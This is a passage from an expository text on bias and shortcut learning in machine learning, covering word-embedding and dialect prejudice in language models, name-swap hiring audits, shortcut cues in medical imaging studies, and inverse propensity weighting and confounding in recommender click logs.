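One response to these results is that the vectors are useful because they describe the world accurately. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the same work, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) give the example of a historian who uses old job advertisements to infer whether men or women did a certain job. The historian needs the same associations that would be harmful in a hiring tool. Deleting them would make the system's description of the world less accurate, and prejudice could still return through related words. Caliskan-Islam et al. therefore prefer to keep the associations and control how the system acts on them.

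The opposing argument is that an employer who judges an applicant by a group average is using facts about other people to judge one person. If the task is to find out whether this applicant can program, gender is not a relevant feature, and using it is a shortcut even if it predicts well. This harms people who differ from the average, such as a good programmer in a group with few programmers. Acting on the average can also preserve it, because an employer who hires few women for a job helps keep the number of women in that job low. The objection applies even when the statistics are accurate.

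Caliskan-Islam and colleagues agree that gender stereotypes would be bad for evaluating applicants. The two sides still disagree about whether to remove the information or restrict its use, and about whether a group average is ever fair evidence about a person. The argument that the associations are accurate also applies to only some of the results. Employment statistics can explain why "nurse" is close to "she", but no comparable fact makes "Jamal" less pleasant than "Brad".

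Accurate associations can also produce inaccurate output. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2016 Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". If 40% of the people in an occupation are women and a translator always picks the more likely pronoun, it will call all of the women "he".

Better evidence about a person reduces the accuracy gained from using the group average. Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women on a hospital's staff are doctors and the rest are nurses. Half of the doctors perform surgery, but only 1% of the nurses do. Among staff who perform surgery, 99% of the men and 93% of the women are doctors, so the gap between men and women shrinks from 40 percentage points to 6.

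Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave a similar problem to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The problem involved a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude. In another experiment, the models were given a scenario in which a man and a woman had both performed surgery and someone thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. GPT-4o's median rating of this opinion was 2 out of 7 for both fairness and accuracy, and Claude's was 1 for both. People had given median ratings of 3 to 4.

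Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' estimates suggest otherwise. In nearly every session of the first experiment, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and the opinion is wrong. The charge of hypocrisy fits the human participants better, since they tended to think that some nurses perform surgery.

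### Removed features and their proxies

Deleting a feature that everyone agrees shouldn't count may not remove the bias. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had built an experimental tool to score job applicants, using ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms, but could not be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It also favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on men's résumés. Amazon abandoned the project and published no measurements, so the size of the bias is unknown.

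A few weak proxies can together reveal a removed feature. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and a certain verb appears on 30% of the men's résumés and 10% of the women's. A résumé with that verb has a 75% chance of being a man's. If three such verbs occur independently within each group and a résumé contains all three, the odds that it is a man's are 27 to 1, or about 96%. A classifier trained on biased past decisions can therefore learn to favour these verbs even when gender has been removed from its data. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity after the identifying details were removed.

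### Judgements based on dialect

Dialect can act as a proxy for race in this way. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave language models tweets in African American English or Standardized American English. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to different adjectives after prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". The prompts never mentioned race. One setting used 2,019 tweets and their translations into the standard dialect, so the meaning was the same. Another used unrelated tweets, which also differed in topic.

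Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For writers of African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were closest to the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study, while the associations from direct questions were closest to those reported in 2012. The researchers also tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could explain the results, and concluded that it couldn't adequately do so.

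Training on human feedback seems to have changed only the explicit stereotypes. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the explicit adjectives averaged −0.22 for GPT-3, which was not trained on feedback, and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which was. The adjectives for dialect averaged −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out the racism that people readily recognise, and that few people think to check for prejudice about dialect. The models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Larger models also had weaker explicit stereotypes but stronger ones about dialect.

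The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a single text was the only evidence, their outputs favored conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect. For defendants described as murderers, their outputs favored the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with the standard dialect. These figures are evidence of a consistent association, but they do not estimate its effect on real trials, which are not decided from a single text. The newest model in the study dates from 2023, and later models may behave differently.

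### Audits that change a name

In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with African American names. Caliskan and colleagues found that the European American names in the experiment also had word vectors closer to those of pleasant words than the African American names did.

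Audits of language models use the same design but can be much larger. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to measure the difference in predicted callback rates between Black and White applicants. With so many pairs, even a gap as small as one percentage point is statistically significant.

The findings vary in direction as well as size. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening résumés reproduced many of the gender and race disparities of older hiring software. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews other audits. In one, models gave the least advantageous advice when the name suggested a Black woman. In another, which used over 750,000 prompts, the models' hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded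 White and female.

The same review describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Without it, 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives on average. They also found that asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did.

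The wording of the job advertisement may partly explain the disagreement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) stated applicants' race explicitly and varied the advertisement. Some open-weight models favoured non-White applicants when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. An audit that averaged over both kinds of advertisement could find almost no bias even if race affected the result in every case.

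Names are imperfect cues for race because they can also suggest a person's age, social class or religion. If a model's output changes when only the name changes, the model is responding to the name, but researchers need to test many names to work out which of these associations is responsible.

### From a measured gap to a changed decision

None of these tests on models measures how a deployed system's decisions would change. In some systems, word associations affect the output directly. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. It would give a review a lower score if the actor's name sounded African American. A hiring system has more steps between the associations and the decision, and those steps can shrink or enlarge a gap between groups.

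Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and one group scores 2 points lower on average because of its names. If the employer interviews everyone above the other group's average, 42% of the lower-scoring group get interviews instead of 50%, a drop of 16%. If the cutoff is 20 points higher, 1.4% get interviews instead of 2.3%, a drop of 39%. The same bias therefore removes a larger proportion of the group's interviews when the employer is more selective.

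People may then overrule the scores or trust them too much, and an audit of the model alone can't measure either. Sending matched applications to real employers, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, tests the whole process but doesn't show whether the software or the recruiter caused a difference in invitations. To separate the two, an employer would have to vary whether recruiters see the model's scores and compare whom they invite.

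## Case reports from medical imaging

Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from medicine, because hospitals differ in equipment, patients and routines. Testing a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data therefore tests it under a natural distribution shift. Medical researchers call this external validation. Internal validation uses held-back data from the training hospitals.

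### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labelling there was also looser, since a scan counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

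The table shows each network's AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
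| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but no more than 0.815 on any single system. AUC measures how often a scan with pneumonia is scored above one without, and the pooled score is higher because many of these pairs compare scans from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, regardless of what the lungs show, ranks 73% of random pairs correctly and ties on another 25%, which count as half, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and got 0.861.

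A network can only use such a rule if it can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do so correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. Metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side were a strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, an average of 36 per scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

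Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily prevent shortcut learning. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable scans at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's scans were stored with inverted colours.

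To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two larger systems, keeping the overall rate at 5%. With a rate of 5% in both systems, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that unequal rates inflate the AUC on the pooled test. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

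In the main experiment, the network trained on both systems had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so the clearest harm was a misleading pooled test result. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, this network wrongly flagged 29% of scans without pneumonia in the pooled test, but 77% in Indiana and 77% at NIH. Reporting results for each hospital separately would have revealed much of the problem without testing at a third hospital.

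External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest drain that doctors have inserted to treat it. A network that detects the drain could pass these tests and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

In the pneumonia data, each hospital had patients with and without the disease, but early COVID-19 datasets often took their positive and negative images from separate sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed a typical one. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the left and right markers, therefore predicted the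 label perfectly.

Networks trained on these data did very well on held-out scans from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on scans from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed it too. It also appeared when models were tested only on positive scans in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

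Attribution maps highlighted the markers and the edges of the images, so the researchers edited those parts. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold and lowered the positive image's by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised its predicted odds.

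Choosing more similar sources didn't fix the problem. The Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region, but from separate collections made at different times, and networks trained on them also did badly on the other dataset. Group DRO can't help either, because the data contain no exceptions to the link between collection and label. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative scans. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) supports the emphasis on data collection. It reports that COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, contained cues in image sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals did not.

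DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease, because half of the performance disappeared on outside data and some of the rest probably came from cues that carry over to that data, such as the patient's position. The exact split is uncertain, but the marker swaps leave little doubt that the models used shortcuts. Probably few patients were affected. According to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, DeGrave thought such models were rarely, if ever, used clinically, partly because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

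### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a scan shouldn't be able to show. They used over 25,000 X-rays from a long-running study of osteoarthritis. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The researchers wrote that the networks had not found a hidden truth about beans or beer in the knee, but Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* adds that the researchers also ruled out chance.

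Differences between clinics are enough to produce scores like these. Suppose two clinics scan the same number of people, and 70% of those at one drink beer, compared with 40% at the other. A network that recognises only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.65. Dartmouth Health names X-ray equipment and site markers among the cues, and says the networks could also learn the year of a scan. Attempts to remove these cues had little success because the networks learned others. Some of the signal for beer may also have come from anatomy, since a knee gives some indication of a person's sex, age or weight, which are related to what people drink.

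The result would have looked convincing with a more plausible target, which makes it a warning about method. If the same networks had "predicted" future dementia with an AUC of 0.73, the large dataset, held-back test set and heatmap would all have seemed to support a medical discovery. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary from 2026, notes that the bean predictions came with heatmaps too. Researchers who claim that a network detects something in a scan that doctors can't could use absurd targets as a control, by training the same network to predict a few irrelevant facts about the same patients. If it succeeds at those as well, the main result needs much stronger evidence.

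### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The networks had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers mostly failed to find an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build only 0.65. The networks still worked when the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, and usually when given only a ninth of the image. They also worked on images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

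The X-ray results held up at outside hospitals, so quirks of individual hospitals alone are unlikely to explain them, but the finding may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex carried over between institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

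Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models appear to use race in ways that lead to different outcomes. Their experiments don't show this, because the researchers trained networks to recognise race and did not measure any new disparities in diagnosis. Earlier work had found such disparities, but a model can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined the link between how strongly a model encodes demographic attributes and how unfair its predictions are. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or to recognise scans with no abnormal findings. They then froze each model's internal representation and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from it. They used the classifier's performance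 to measure how strongly the model encoded the attribute. To measure unfairness, they compared how often the model wrongly cleared ill patients in different groups.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that the researchers highlight. Gaps between age groups reached 30%. Group DRO and a method that penalises the network for encoding the attribute could nearly close some of the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. In some tasks, though, fairer models were worse in other ways, such as producing less reliable predicted probabilities for some groups.

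These corrections often did not carry over to new hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston had larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were positively but only weakly related. Overall accuracy carried over much better. One model trained in California had almost no gap between men and women there. On the Boston scans, it wrongly cleared ill women 3.9 percentage points more often than in California, but ill men only 0.8 points more often. A developer can't prevent this by balancing error rates where the model was trained, because moving to a new hospital may change each group's error rate by a different amount.

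Yang and colleagues compared ways to select a model using only data from the original hospital. The models that encoded the demographic attribute least tended to be the fairest elsewhere. Selecting the model with the smallest fairness gap on the original hospital's data worked less well. However, removing the attribute isn't always desirable, since sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

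### Testing whether encoding causes unfairness

A correlation between a model's encoding of an attribute and its unfairness doesn't prove that one causes the other. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore varied the encoding deliberately. It defined a shortcut more narrowly, as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition allows for attributes such as age, which can be a legitimate guide to disease.

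The test has three steps.

1. Add a second output to the diagnostic network that predicts the patient's age. Its training signal can strengthen the age information in the shared layers or, when reversed, weaken it.
2. Train many versions with different strengths of this signal. Brown and colleagues used 25 strengths and five random seeds, which gave 125 networks.
3. Measure how well each network encodes age and how much its error rates vary with age. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

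They also changed the training data for one condition, fluid around the lungs. In the original data, patients with the condition were about three years older on average than those without it. In a "biased" version the difference was 11 years, and in a "balanced" version the ages were about the same. The table shows the correlation between encoding and unfairness. A positive number means that networks with stronger encoding were less fair.

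| Condition | Attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Original | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Biased | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart | Race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne | Age | Original | 0.18 (not significant) |

The test detected the shortcut that the researchers had strengthened and found none in the balanced data. It also showed that how well a network encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it uses age as a shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age with balanced training data and 47% with biased data. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' correlations, which compare models trained on the same data. When age is usefully linked to disease in the training data, a model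 that encodes age more strongly has more opportunity to exploit that link.

The network encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main reason. Other possible reasons include acne looking different in older people or there being too few examples. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original lung data, so the test doesn't separate the two cases clearly. The test also doesn't measure how much of the unfairness a shortcut causes, only whether one is present.

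### Medical foundation models

Medical foundation models, like CLIP, are general models that developers use to build many classifiers. Their representations also encode where an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 such models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the images more by centre than by biology. When the researchers correlated centre with diagnosis in the training data, models in which technical cues were more accessible made more errors.

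In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a simple classifier using the representation from any of 11 models could identify with 99% to 100% accuracy which of four scanners had produced a blood cell image. It identified the type of cell with 78% to 97% accuracy. The accuracy of scanner identification didn't predict how much a model's performance fell on new datasets, but that accuracy was so similar across the 11 models that it could hardly have predicted differences between them.

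*RoentMod* (2026) adds signs of a disease to healthy chest X-rays and tests how models' predictions change. In existing models, including foundation models, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. This may be a shortcut based on diseases that often occur together. But some diseases look alike on an X-ray, so a radiologist might also become more suspicious of pneumonia after seeing fluid in the lungs.

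Scanning the same tissue on several machines gives a cleaner comparison, because only the scanner changes. The 2026 review of foundation models describes a method that trains a model to represent these matching scans similarly. When the task was to predict a mutation in a cancer gene, the method reduced the variation between scanners from 0.389 to 0.121 and raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.768, so weakening the scanner cue did not reduce accuracy in this case.

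The way researchers divide their data can hide shortcut learning. In cross-validation, they repeatedly train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) points out that if they pool images from different scanners before dividing them, the scanners used for testing also appear in every training set. Holding back all the images from one scanner at a time for testing avoids this overlap.

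### How common are these failures?

A case report can show that a model relied on a particular cue, especially if the researchers changed the cue and the prediction changed too. It can also show that standard tests missed the problem. But case reports can't be used to estimate how common shortcut learning is, because researchers choose cases where they expect problems, and a model that turns out to be sound is less likely to lead to a paper. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, studied COVID-19 models because the data were almost ideal for producing shortcuts.

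Estimating how common shortcut learning is would require a representative sample of models. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 691 AI medical devices by late 2023, most of them in radiology. Researchers could test a random sample of these at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the agency did not require external validation.

Reviews of external validation come closer to showing how often shortcut learning occurs, but they count performance losses from any cause. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, on outside data. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients they detect, stayed above 85% in most external tests. Losses can have causes other than shortcuts. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining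 and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, possibly because the patients or the disease changed over the longer period it covered.

Imaging systems can also do well in practice, as in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software selected the mammograms that needed two readers and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists made the decisions. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. False positives did not rise significantly.

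Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. This was 12% lower with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) says that randomised trials also provide strong evidence of benefit in colonoscopy. These trials show that any shortcuts remaining in the software didn't cancel out the benefits in those clinics, but they don't prove that it is free of shortcuts, because they test it together with doctors who can overrule it.

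Results from Norway suggest that some mammography systems also perform well at new hospitals. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares AUCs from studies of the national screening programme. Three commercial systems scored between 0.921 and 0.928, and a model trained on the programme's own mammograms scored 0.925. Training on local data gave no visible advantage, although the systems differ in other ways. In contrast, the pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC 0.107 higher than the one from NIH on Mount Sinai's scans.

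## Biases in the click logs that train recommenders

A recommender helps create its own training data, because people can click only on what it shows them. A typical system logs each item it shows, who saw it, its position on the page and whether the person clicked. A model learns from this log to predict how likely a user is to click on an item. The system then scores the available items for each visitor, shows the highest-scoring ones and logs the response, which becomes training data for the next version of the model.

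Clicks depend on what people like, but also on which items the system showed them, where those items appeared on the page and how popular they already were. A model trained only to predict clicks does not have to separate these influences.

### Exposure and popularity

Suppose 10% of listeners shown either of two songs would play it. The system shows the first song to 10,000 people and the second to 100, so the log contains about 1,000 plays of the first and 10 of the second. A recommender that counts plays will keep favouring the first. Dividing plays by showings helps, but the second song's rate is very uncertain, since 10 plays could easily have been 5 or 15. If the system had never shown the second song, the log would contain no evidence about it.

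*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the films in MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings, have about 65% of the ratings. People also tend to rate things they enjoy, so high ratings are over-represented, especially for popular items. The researchers replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, so that five stars count for less when nearly everyone gives five stars. Across four datasets and six algorithms, this spread recommendations more evenly over the items with very little loss of accuracy. But some films are popular because they are good, and the ratings alone can't show how much of a film's advantage comes from its quality.

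Attempts to clean a click log can worsen the imbalance between popular and niche items. Some clicks are accidents, so developers often give less weight to clicks that the model predicts poorly. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, point out that the model also predicts genuine clicks on niche items poorly, because it has few examples of them. Suppose a log has 900 clicks on popular items and 100 on niche ones, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the filter gives them average weights of 0.9 and 0.6, the weighted ratio rises to 13.5 to 1. The researchers proved that the ratio always rises if the weights fall as the loss (the model's prediction error) rises and niche clicks tend to have higher losses.

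Filtering drops training examples with large errors because a large error is treated as a sign of a bad label. Just Train Twice does the reverse, copying the examples that a first network gets wrong, because it treats those errors as a sign of a neglected group. Zeng and colleagues' remedy is to filter less strictly for less popular items. This generally improved on uniform filtering, though with one type of network, ordinary training without a filter was often just as good.

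### Position on the page

Suppose a search page shows item A at rank 1 and item B at rank 5 in each of 1,000 searches. Every user looks at rank 1, but only 20% look as far as rank 5. If A gets 100 clicks and B gets 40, A has more than twice as many clicks, but B appealed to 20% of the 200 people who saw it, while A appealed to 10% of the 1,000 who saw it.

The correction divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position, which researchers call the propensity. Each click on B counts as 1/0.2 = 5 clicks, for a total of 200, and A still has 100. This is inverse propensity weighting, a technique that statisticians also use for surveys and medical studies. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used it to train a search engine. They score a new ranking system S by

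(1/n) Σ rank_S(y) / p(y),

where n is the number of searches, the sum covers every clicked result y, rank_S(y) is the place S would give that result, and p(y) is the propensity at its original position. Lower scores are better, because they mean that S puts relevant results near the top.

In the example, putting A first and B second gives a sum of 100 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 500. Putting B first gives a lower sum, 200 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 400, so B should go first. With unweighted clicks, the sum is 180 with A first and 240 with B first, so A would stay at the top.

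The weighting works because a relevant result that users see with probability p contributes 1/p when they see it and nothing when they don't, which averages out to 1. It needs no information about results without clicks. Random mistaken clicks add the same amount to every system's score on average, so with enough data they don't change which system scores best. However, people may click the top result because they trust the ranking, even after looking at other results. The simple version of the method doesn't correct for this, although the researchers note that the model can be extended to do so.

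A developer can estimate the propensities by reordering results at random. If a result gets clicks in 10% of searches at rank 1 and 2% at rank 5, users look at rank 5 about a fifth as often. Joachims and colleagues did this for a week on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They then trained two rankers on 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with weights and one without. In a live comparison that mixed results from the two, users preferred the weighted ranker in 95 searches and the unweighted one in 60, with 102 ties.

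They also simulated clicks on a collection in which human judges had rated the relevance of every result. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker approached the performance of one trained on all the human ratings. The unweighted ranker hardly improved, because more clicks from the same biased process repeat the same error.

### Ratings that nobody gave

A similar method can correct for missing ratings. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. A doctor who gives a drug only to the patients most likely to benefit can't use their average recovery to predict how everyone else would respond. The observed ratings of a film have the same problem if mostly people who expected to like it watched it. To estimate a recommender's average error over U users and I items, Schnabel and colleagues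 compute

(1/(U·I)) Σ δ(u, i) / P(u, i),

where the sum covers the observed ratings, δ is the error for user u and item i, and P is the probability that this user would rate this item.

They tested the formula on a completed set of film ratings, so they knew the true errors. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, and made a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star one. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another did the same to some four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging the error over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better because its mistakes were on one-star ratings, which were rarely revealed. The formula's weighted estimates matched the true values.

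Weighting also improved training on real data. In a Yahoo dataset, 15,400 users had rated songs of their own choice, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs chosen at random. On the random songs, a standard recommender had a mean squared error of 1.891, compared with 0.989 for the weighted version. For coats in a simulated online shop, the improvement was smaller, from 1.202 to 1.093. Estimating the propensities for the Yahoo data required some ratings of randomly chosen songs, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

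### The price of weighting

Small propensities make the estimates noisy. In the search example, B's 40 clicks have a standard deviation of about 6, so the weighted total of 200 has a standard deviation of about 31. If only 1% of users looked at B's position, the log would contain about two clicks on B, each with a weight of 100, so a single accidental click would add 100 to the total. The total would still be 200 on average, but its standard deviation would be about 141.

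Clipping is a common way to reduce the noise from large weights. It limits the weights by setting a minimum propensity, but brings back some of the bias. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the weighted ranker did worse than the unweighted one when there were few clicks, and clipping reduced the problem. Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of appearing, because they have no clicks to weight.

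The method also depends on accurate propensities, and underestimating them is worse than overestimating them. Schnabel and colleagues showed that each user-item pair contributes a bias proportional to 1 − P/P̂, where P̂ is the estimated propensity. This factor is 0.9 when the estimate is ten times too high and −9 when it is ten times too low. In the search example, a developer who thinks that 5% of users look at rank 5 will conclude that B appeals to 80% of users. A developer who thinks that 50% look will put B's appeal at 8%, which is too low but closer to the truth than the unweighted 4%.

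### A recorded confounder

Unlike most systems that learn from observational data, a recommender need not have hidden confounders, because its developers can record everything it used to choose each item. In the chocolate and Nobel prize example, the model had no record of national wealth. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the advertising company Criteo, shows how ordinary engineering can still hide a confounder from a recommender. In the paper's example, a team trains a click model each day on the previous day's log, and the model can use two features of each user, x₁ and x₂.

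- Day 0: The system recommends at random. The team trains a model that uses only x₁.
- Day 1: The team deploys this model, with a small share of random recommendations to keep learning, and clicks increase. They then train a model that uses both features.
- Day 2: They deploy the new model, and clicks increase again. But x₂ is expensive to maintain, so the team drops it and trains an x₁ model on the Day 2 log, just as they did on Day 0.
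- Day 3: They deploy the x₁ model, and it gets fewer clicks than the same kind of model did on Day 1.
- Days 4 and 5: The click rate recovers without any repair.

Suppose x₂ records whether a user is a keen or a reluctant clicker, with equal numbers of each, and x₁ is the same for everyone. A travel advertisement gets clicks from 20% of keen users and 1% of reluctant ones, and a food advertisement gets clicks from 18% and 5%. If everyone has to see the same advertisement, food is better, with clicks from 11.5% of users against 10.5% for travel. A system with access to x₂ can get even more clicks by showing travel to keen users and food to reluctant ones.

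On Day 2 the system does that, apart from 10% random choices. As a result, travel has a click rate of about 19% in the log and food about 6%. A model trained on this log without x₂ predicts a much higher click rate for travel, so the system shows travel to everyone, and the actual click rate falls to about 10.5%. Because x₂ influenced both which advertisement people saw and whether they clicked, leaving it out made it a confounder. This was harmless on Day 0 because the system chose at random. The Day 4 model is trained on the log from Day 3, when the choice again ignored x₂, so the few random recommendations show that food is better.

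The correct click rate for an advertisement a comes from averaging over the dropped feature:

P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | x₁),

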